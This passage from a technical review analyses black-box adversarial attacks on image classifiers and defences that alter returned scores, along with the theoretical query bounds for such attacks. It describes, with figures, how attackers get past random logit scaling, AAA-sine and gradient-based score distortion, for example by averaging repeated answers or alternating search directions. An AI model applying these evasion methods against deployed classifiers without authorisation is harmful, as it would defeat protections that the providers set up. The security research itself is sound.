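| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% (2,651) | 27.5% (21) | 48.5% (14) |

With the widest range, Square Attack's successful runs took only 14 queries on average. The attack probably either succeeds early or gets stuck, because it compares each new image with the lowest loss seen so far. If a small m makes one image look close to the decision boundary, later images with larger values of m look worse even when they are better. In a test of query limits, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine robustness, but an attack that got stuck early would also gain little from extra queries.

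The defence makes the confidence scores less reliable. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and to 0.045 with the wider one. The network's accuracy is 95.53%, so assigning 100% confidence to every prediction would give an error of 0.0447. With the wider range, the scores therefore contain little more information than the label.

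An attacker can recover much of the lost success rate by averaging repeated answers for each image. On the same network, with m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack succeeded 40% of the time with one answer per image, 55% with ten and 74% with a hundred. With a hundred answers, successful attacks took about 2,200 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network.

The adaptive attack that Dashtbani and colleagues test only averages, and does not use the ratio between two differences of logits. The defence multiplies every logit by the same m, so this ratio does not depend on m. An attacker could compute it under their assumptions, which are that the provider returns the scaled logits and that the attacker knows how the defence works.

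### Altered scores without randomness

An attacker cannot average out the distortion from a deterministic defence by repeating queries. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) introduced one such defence, AAA, which keeps the label but changes the loss that the attacker computes. The simplest version divides the range of losses into short intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals of length 0.1, a true loss of 0.38 becomes 0.32, and vice versa. An attacker who knows this can maximise the reported loss, so a second version, AAA-sine, uses a curve that rises in some places and falls in others. The paper reported an accuracy above 60% after 2,500 attack queries in its own tests.

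Two groups later found the same way around AAA-sine. Their attacks minimise the reported loss until they stop making progress, then maximise it until they get stuck again, and keep alternating. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used this method to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues' version, Pendulum, raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the mean number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946. Fu and colleagues propose a defence that breaks the curve into many short pieces, alternately rising and falling, so that neither direction is reliable for long.

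### The Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues proposed using the classifier's gradients to choose how to alter the returned probabilities. Let f be the true margin loss and f̃ the loss computed from the returned probabilities. Their Gradient Confusion Defense is designed to minimise the inner product ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, so that following the apparent gradient leads away from the true one. The defence must keep the top class the same, return a valid probability vector, and keep the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities at or below 0.5.

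Solving this exactly is circular, because the gradient of f̃ depends on how the solution changes with the image. The defence therefore assumes that the altered logits respond to the image as the true ones do. It uses the slopes of all the logits to compute the logit gradient that would most oppose the true direction, then searches for probabilities that match it. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and restores the top class if necessary.

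The corrections may explain why the average total change on ImageNet was 0.58, above the stated limit of 0.5. Random logit scaling changed the probabilities by 0.33 on average. Javeri and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and about 15% more computing time per query, but they do not measure calibration error.

The reported angles between the gradients on ten ImageNet images range from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. All are below 90°, so the gradients are not opposed. If progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle, as in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, an angle of 50° multiplies the number of steps by 2.4, and 84.4° multiplies it by about 105.

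### Theorem 4.3 and its interpretation

The theorem concerns a hypothetical provider who uses the true loss for each answer with probability p and the altered loss otherwise. Let A be the average squared length of the true gradient over the attacker's T steps, and let B be the average inner product between the true and altered gradients, all after smoothing. For an attacker who follows gradient estimates, the theorem states that

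p·A + (1 − p)·B ≤ C(p)/√T,

where C(p) depends on the dimension, the perturbation budget and the Lipschitz constants. Rearranging gives

A ≤ C(p)/(p√T) − ((1 − p)/p)·B.

Javeri and colleagues argue that a negative B raises the right-hand side and so forces the attacker to make more queries. As p approaches zero, the right-hand side can become arbitrarily large. But the inequality only limits A from above. If the gradient's length never exceeds 1, A is at most 1 with or without a defence. With p = 0.1 and B = −0.5, the theorem only requires A to be below some number greater than 4.5, which is true whether the attack succeeds or fails.

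The actual defence uses p = 0, which removes the true gradient's squared length from the inequality and leaves B ≤ C(0)/√T. B is positive at the measured angles, so this bound favours the attacker. If the angle never exceeds 84.4° and the altered gradient is always at least half as long as the true one, the theorem guarantees that A is at most about 20·C(0)/√T. This limit tends to zero as T grows, so the attack reaches points with small gradients. Measurements on ten images cannot establish that these conditions always hold.

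A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the altered scores reverse the sign of a change in loss. For very small Gaussian steps, this probability is the angle between the gradients of the original and altered losses divided by 180°, or 28% at 50°. The bound subtracts a correction proportional to the step size and the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, if both losses have a smoothness constant equal to their gradient length, the correction cancels the 28% once the step size exceeds about 0.0001. Square Attack's steps are much larger and not Gaussian. Even where the bound applies, it covers only one comparison, and an attacker can still make progress if most comparisons are right.

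### Results with a limit of 1,000 queries

Javeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the limit in most of the tests above. The table gives some of their success rates.

| Classifier and dataset | Attack | Undefended | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
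| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 87.1% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Bandits, ℓ∞ | 76.5% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square, ℓ∞ | 97.9% | 26.7% | 33.8% |

The reductions are large, but 1,000 queries were sometimes too few even without a defence. The bandit attack failed on almost a quarter of images on the undefended ViT-B/16, a transformer network. With such a low limit, the test cannot distinguish a defence that stops an attack from one that delays it by a few thousand queries. The new defence was not always the best. Random logit scaling held the ℓ∞ bandit attack on CIFAR-10 to 25.1%, and AAA-sine did better against Square Attack on ViT-B/16.

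Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The version that averages ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images, and Pendulum succeeded on 30.1%. They report 30.1% as the worst case, but ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%. The defence is deterministic, so averaging its identical answers only wastes queries, and Pendulum was designed for AAA. Neither version shows what an attacker who knew this defence could do. The worst-case figures for AAA-sine and random logit scaling, 40.5% and 36.2%, were still higher than 33.8%.

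### What a security guarantee would require

An upper bound on an attacker's error is a guarantee for one method. If a defence raises the bound, that method may still do better than the bound, and another method may have a better bound. In convex optimisation, for example, independent noise worsens the guarantee for two-point gradient descent from d/ε² queries to about d²σ²/ε⁴, ignoring other constants. But methods with regret of order d^(3/2)·√T, such as the one in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*, need only about d³/ε² queries despite the noise, which is fewer when ε is small enough.

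To show that a defence forces every attacker to make many queries, a theorem must give a lower bound that holds for all methods. The bound must also cover a set of classifiers that the attacker cannot tell apart in advance, because for a single known classifier, some method returns the right adversarial example without any queries.

The lower bounds for stochastic convex optimisation hold for all methods, but they do not provide this guarantee. They typically assume independent noise about as large as the range of the loss. The number of queries needed to tell two functions apart is proportional to the noise variance σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 divides that number by 10,000. Random logit scaling does not add independent noise of fixed size, and the Gradient Confusion Defense adds no noise.

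These lower bounds also concern the hardest convex functions in a class, which theorists construct so that function values give as little information as possible about the minimum. Nothing shows that attacking a defended image classifier is equally hard. The classifier's loss is not convex, it tends to have similar slopes with respect to neighbouring pixels, and the attacker needs only to make the margin loss negative, not to minimise it.

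Existing attacks limit the query lower bound that a theorem could prove for defences that preserve every label. Fu and colleagues note that these defences make no difference against label-only attacks. On an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attack HopSkipJump reached a median distance within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 after 5,000 queries. A defence that preserved every label would leave that result unchanged, so it could not raise the median number of queries needed for those images above 5,000.

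## Query counts predicted by the bounds and counts measured in attacks

For an input image to Inception v3, the worst-case bounds predict from a few million to more than 10¹⁷ queries. Attacks on the network usually succeed after hundreds or thousands of queries.

To turn the rates into numbers, suppose the attacker searches an ℓ2 ball of radius R for the minimum of a loss with Lipschitz constant L. The loss anywhere in the ball differs from the loss at the centre by at most LR, so ε is measured as a fraction of LR. The table uses ε = 0.1 and omits constants and logarithms except in the second row. The rows for smooth losses assume the gradient changes by at most L/R per unit of distance. The last column repeats the calculation for the 7,450 values that remain when Bandits-TD groups pixels into 6 × 6 tiles. The measured counts are means over successful untargeted ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3,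 with a cap of 10,000 queries.

| Bound or attack | Formula | Full image | With tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, Lipschitz loss | d²/ε⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| The same with published constants | 576·d²/ε⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| One value, smooth loss | d²/ε³ | 7 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| One value, regret d^(3/2)·√T | d³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Two values, Lipschitz loss | d/ε² | 27 million | 745,000 |
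| Exact values, smooth loss | d/ε | 2.7 million | 74,500 |
| NES | measured | 2,938 | – |
| Bandit attack | measured | 2,690 | 1,858 |
| Square Attack | measured | 1,100 | – |

The constant 576 comes from the theorem of Flaxman and colleagues for Lipschitz losses. On a ball, with losses between −LR and LR, their regret bound is 2LR·√(6d)·T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret falls to 0.1·LR once T reaches (2√(6d)/0.1)⁴ = 576d²/0.1⁴.

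The regret rate of d^(3/2)·√T comes from *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*, which assumes neither smoothness nor strong convexity. It gives the largest count in the table without constants, because its better dependence on ε only helps when ε is below 1/√d, or about 0.002. The theorem also multiplies this rate by the fifth power of 100·ln(100Td/p), where p is the permitted failure probability. For 2 × 10¹⁸ queries and p = 0.01, that factor is about 10¹⁹, and the query count grows with its square.

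### A matching lower bound for noisy values

The first row of the table is not the result of a loose proof. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, proved that no algorithm can do much better if each query returns one value with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. For L = R = 1 and sufficiently large d, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

- d²/ε⁴ queries if ε is between d^(−1/4) and 1/2, or
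- d^(5/2)/ε² queries if ε is smaller than d^(−1/4).

At d = 268,203, the threshold d^(−1/4) is 0.044, so the first case applies at ε = 0.1. The bandit gradient descent of Flaxman and colleagues is therefore optimal for this problem up to constant factors. Rajaraman and Han say they guided GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which developed both the hard functions and the proofs.

If no method can solve the worst-case problem in far fewer than 10¹⁴ queries, attackers must be solving an easier one. The table below estimates how much each difference between the two problems reduces the query count.

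| What differs in an attack | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, repeatable values | 27 million times | Bounds for one and two values |
| A loss close to linear | 120 times | Calculation for a linear loss |
| A sign change instead of a minimum | 20 times | One-step test on ImageNet |
| Fewer dimensions | 1.7 to 2.4 times with tiles, at least 20 times in AutoZOOM | Measured query counts |
| Structured gradients | 1.2 to 5.5 times | Measured query counts |

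The first three reductions together lower the count from 7 × 10¹⁴ to about 10,700. The last two overlap, because tiling works only if neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, so multiplying them would be wrong.

### Exact values

Against a deterministic classifier, two-point feedback reduces the query bound from d²/ε⁴ to d/ε², a factor of d/ε², or 27 million. This is by far the largest reduction in the table.

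The comparison assumes noise about as large as the whole range of the loss. Realistic noise has a much smaller effect. When Qin and colleagues added noise to the inputs of a ResNet-50, NES needed less than five times as many queries, even with each failed attack counted as 10,000 queries. If a provider added enough noise to raise the attacker's query count to the figure in the first row of the table, the scores would be useless to everyone else.

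### Losses far from the worst case

The hard functions of Rajaraman and Han show what a worst-case loss looks like. They split the point being queried into two halves, a and b. The loss is a smoothed maximum of two terms:

- the squared distance from a to a hidden target, minus a constant, and
- a steep penalty that is small only if b is close to a multiple of Wa, where W is a hidden matrix.

The points with a small penalty form a narrow tube. Outside it, the penalty dominates the loss, so the loss values contain almost no information about the target. The learner must therefore learn about W before it can find the target efficiently. For an Inception v3 image, W would have about 18 billion entries.

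Linear losses require fewer queries, even with noise. Rajaraman and Han give the best possible regret for linear losses as d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This converts to d²/ε² queries, or 7 × 10¹² at ε = 0.1, which is a hundredth of the count for the worst convex loss.

With exact values, a linear loss takes at most d + 1 queries, and slightly fewer if an approximate minimum is enough. Suppose that the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. Measuring n slopes then captures on average a fraction n/d of its squared length, whichever perpendicular directions the attacker chooses. The best step within the ball lowers the loss by at most

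LR·√(n/d)

on average. The largest possible drop is LR, so coming within 0.1·LR of the minimum requires √(n/d) = 0.9. This gives n = 0.81d, or about 217,000 queries, which is 120 times fewer than 27 million.

The success of one-step attacks suggests that a real classifier's loss, though not linear, is often close enough to linear within the perturbation budget for this calculation to be informative.

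### A sign change instead of a minimum

The attacker needs the loss to fall below zero, which may take only a small part of the largest possible drop. If the required part is a fraction s, the linear calculation gives

n = s²·d.

Because s is squared, the count falls quickly as s decreases, from 217,000 at s = 0.9 to 10,700 at s = 0.2 and 670 at s = 0.05.

In the one-step test by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, the attack succeeded on most images with only 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest set at random. The random signs cancel on average, so for a linear loss this step achieves a fifth of the largest possible drop. For most images, s is therefore at most about 0.2.

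The NES results suggest that s is often smaller. Under the ℓ∞ norm, successful attacks averaged 1,735 queries, or about 17 steps of size 0.01. Each step followed an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.014 to the gradient. If the gradient keeps the same length throughout, the steps together achieve about 5% of the drop that a single white-box step using the whole budget of 0.05 would. The calculation is only a consistency check, because it estimates s from the same attack it is meant to explain. It also leaves out the 22.2% of images on which NES failed.

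The regret bounds cannot reflect this advantage. The two-point bound on simple regret, LR·√(d/T), improves on keeping the original image only when T is larger than d. The theorem therefore guarantees no progress in the first 268,203 queries, even though in the linear model the loss starts falling with the first few slopes. A larger ε does not help, because d/ε² is still at least d when ε = 1.

### Low effective dimension

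Tiling divides d by 36, which reduces the two-point count by a factor of 36, the counts proportional to d² by about 1,300 and the count proportional to d³ by about 47,000. The lowest count in the tiled column is still 74,500, or 40 times the mean for Bandits-TD. For d/ε² to equal 1,000 at ε = 0.1, the loss would have to depend on only ten dimensions.

The measured benefit of tiling is much smaller than a factor of 36. On the images where NES succeeded, adding tiles to the bandit attack reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.7 under the ℓ∞ norm and 2.4 under ℓ2. One reason is that tiles cannot represent the whole gradient. If the tiled gradient has a cosine similarity of c with the true one, the linear calculation predicts a reduction by a factor of 36c², which reaches 36 only if all the pixels in each tile have the same slope. AutoZOOM's small noise images helped more, reducing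 the number of queries on ImageNet by at least 95%.

With tiles or small noise images, the attacker chooses the smaller space in advance. A loss can also have a low effective dimension in directions that the attacker does not know. Let H be a matrix that limits how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so that

f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ + ½·vᵀHv

for every change v. Let β be the largest eigenvalue of H, and let tr H, its trace, be the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a two-point estimate g measured at a very small radius, the average of gᵀHg is at most (tr H + 2β)·‖∇f(x)‖². With the best step size, the loss therefore falls on average by at least

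‖∇f(x)‖²/(2(tr H + 2β)).

The earlier bound had dβ in place of tr H + 2β. The effective dimension is tr H/β, which equals d if the loss can curve equally in every direction. If the loss curves by at most β in 1,000 directions and is flat in all the others, the effective dimension is 1,000. The attacker can then take steps about 268 times as long as the general bound allows, without knowing which directions curve. How much of the gap this explains depends on the trace of H for real classifiers, and that trace can't be determined from query counts alone.

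Sparse gradients probably do not explain the gap, because Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry looked for sparsity and found none.

### Structured gradients

The linear calculation treats every gradient direction as equally likely. Real gradients are more predictable, from one step to the next and from one pixel to its neighbours.

Reusing old estimates saves few queries by itself. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack without tiles needed 1.4 times fewer queries than NES under the ℓ∞ norm and 1.2 times fewer under ℓ2. Using image structure saves more; on ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 5.5 times fewer queries with squares of uniform colour than with scattered pixels.

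VGG16 is the most extreme case: the random vertical stripes alone produced at least half of Square Attack's successes. If the gradient had no structure, such a pattern on an image with 150,528 values would typically change a linear loss by about 0.3% of the largest possible amount, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. VGG16 must therefore be much more sensitive to stripes than to unstructured noise. The theorems do not assume that an attacker knows this in advance.

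### Dropping convexity

The margin loss of a neural network is not convex, but this cannot explain why attacks need so few queries, because removing the convexity assumption can only raise the worst-case count. Minimising Kleinberg's example, a loss that dips in just one of 2^d orthants, would take a number of queries with more than 80,000 digits.

Up to constant factors, the guarantee for smooth non-convex losses gives the same query count as the two-point bound for convex ones. If the starting loss is LR above the minimum and the gradient changes by at most L/R per unit of distance, it takes 2d/ε² steps to reduce the root-mean-square gradient length to εL. At ε = 0.1 this is 54 million steps, with two queries per step. The search may still end at an input that the classifier labels correctly.

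In practice, the search seems to get stuck at a local minimum only rarely. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Square Attack failed on only 0.3% of images against Inception v3 within 10,000 queries. Even those failures may have had other causes, because the search may have needed more queries or had no adversarial example to find.

### Evading a classifier with one convex class

Other theorems assume that one of the classifier's two classes is a convex set, instead of assuming a convex loss. If the margin loss is convex, the misclassified images form a convex set, because any weighted average of two misclassified images is also misclassified.

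In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels. Their example is a spammer who wants to change a detected message as little as possible so that the filter lets it through. They measured the size of a change by its weighted ℓ1 norm, which is the weighted sum of the absolute changes to the D features. The attacker has to find an undetected message whose change from the original is at most 1 + ε times the size of the smallest change that evades the filter.

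If the detected class is convex, the attacker can do this by testing the corners of ℓ1 balls:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, and let C be their geometric mean.
2. Query the 2D corners of the ℓ1 ball of cost C around the original message. Each corner changes one feature.
3. If the filter detects every corner, it detects the whole ball, because every point in the ball is a weighted average of corners. C becomes the new lower bound.
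4. If a corner is undetected, C becomes the new upper bound. The attacker stops querying at this cost and drops the directions whose corners were detected, because by convexity they stay detected at lower costs.
5. Repeat until the upper bound is at most 1 + ε times the lower bound.

The number of rounds, B, grows only as the logarithm of log(upper/lower)/log(1 + ε). If the initial upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, then B = 7. With D = 268,203, this takes at most 2DB queries, or about 3.75 million.

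A refined version searches one direction for about √B steps before it tests the others, which reduces the order of the bound from BD to B + √B·D. But for B = 7, the constants in the proof cancel the saving. Nelson and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least as many queries as the larger of B and D.

Neither version reconstructs the boundary between the classes, a task that can take exponentially many queries. But the solution always changes a single feature, which makes it a poor model of image attacks, where each pixel has a limited range. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker query any point in the feature space, and acknowledge that real queries have to be legitimate objects such as emails.

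If the undetected class is convex, an ℓ1 ball can touch it between corners, so testing corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues sample the undetected class with a random walk, cut it through the average of the samples, discard the side farther from the original input and repeat. Each cut removes at least a third of the volume with high probability. The method works for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 and takes on the order of D⁵ queries, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10²⁷ for an Inception v3 image.

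The convex detected class is much harder under the norms that image attacks use. For every p > 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, Nelson and colleagues proved that the number of queries grows exponentially with D if ε is small enough. For ℓ2 their bound covers every fixed ε, and every algorithm needs at least

[(1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With ε = 0.1, this is about 1,100 for D = 10 and 2 × 10³⁷ for D = 100. At image dimension, even finding a change within a factor of 100 of the smallest would take about 670,000 queries.

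The difference comes from the shape of the balls. An ℓ1 ball in D dimensions has only 2D corners, and checking them covers the whole ball. An ℓ2 ball is round, so the undetected class could begin just behind a small cap in any direction. Each query rules out only nearby caps, and the number of caps grows exponentially with D.

Label-only attacks on neural networks do not contradict this theorem. HopSkipJump finds small ℓ2 changes within thousands of queries, but it need not come within a fixed factor of the smallest possible change on every classifier whose detected class is convex.

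### Lower bounds on attack queries

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries an attacker needs. Each query returns only the classifier's label, but the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. Only the training set and any random choices made during training are hidden. After q queries, the attacker must output a rule that assigns a small change to every input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker fools the classifier at least half as often as a white-box attacker could, for at least 99% of training sets.

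Their main theorem is a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can output at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that each rule succeeds against at most a fraction P of the classifiers that training might produce. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million (P = 10⁻⁶), the bound for κ = 0.01 is 20 queries. A bound of 1,000 queries would require P to be about 10⁻³⁰¹. The bound is even weaker for attackers who see scores, because each answer then contains more than one bit.

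Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class, and the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set to come close enough to white-box performance. Each stretch of the decision boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so queries elsewhere give no information about it. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it, regardless of the number of training examples.

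The other task is to tell apart two concentric spheres in d dimensions with a small neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of order d on the number of queries for a simplified model, in which the errors form a single cap pointing in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and they expect about d² queries to be enough because an ellipsoid has about d² parameters.

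Another of their theorems gives a bound that grows with accuracy. If the classifier's error rate is at most δ and a white-box attacker can fool it on a fraction η of inputs, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. The theorem assumes that the probability of an error at any one point, including points the attacker can reach, is at most Cδ. On the spheres task, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which a white-box attacker could fool half the time. Even with C = 1, the bound for this network is only 64 queries. For an ImageNet classifier that is wrong on a quarter of images, the bound is less than one query.

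Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that works for any classifier by adding randomness to its decision boundary. Its guaranteed query complexity is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the attacker's budget. At d = 268,203, ignoring constants, this exceeds one query only if the distance between the classes is more than 518 times the attacker's budget.

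None of these bounds covers the attacks in the table of measured counts, because those attackers query the classifier while working on one image and do not need a rule for the whole distribution. In the task with two line segments, an attacker targeting a single point has to learn only the boundary near that point, and the number of queries needed to do so need not grow with the training set.
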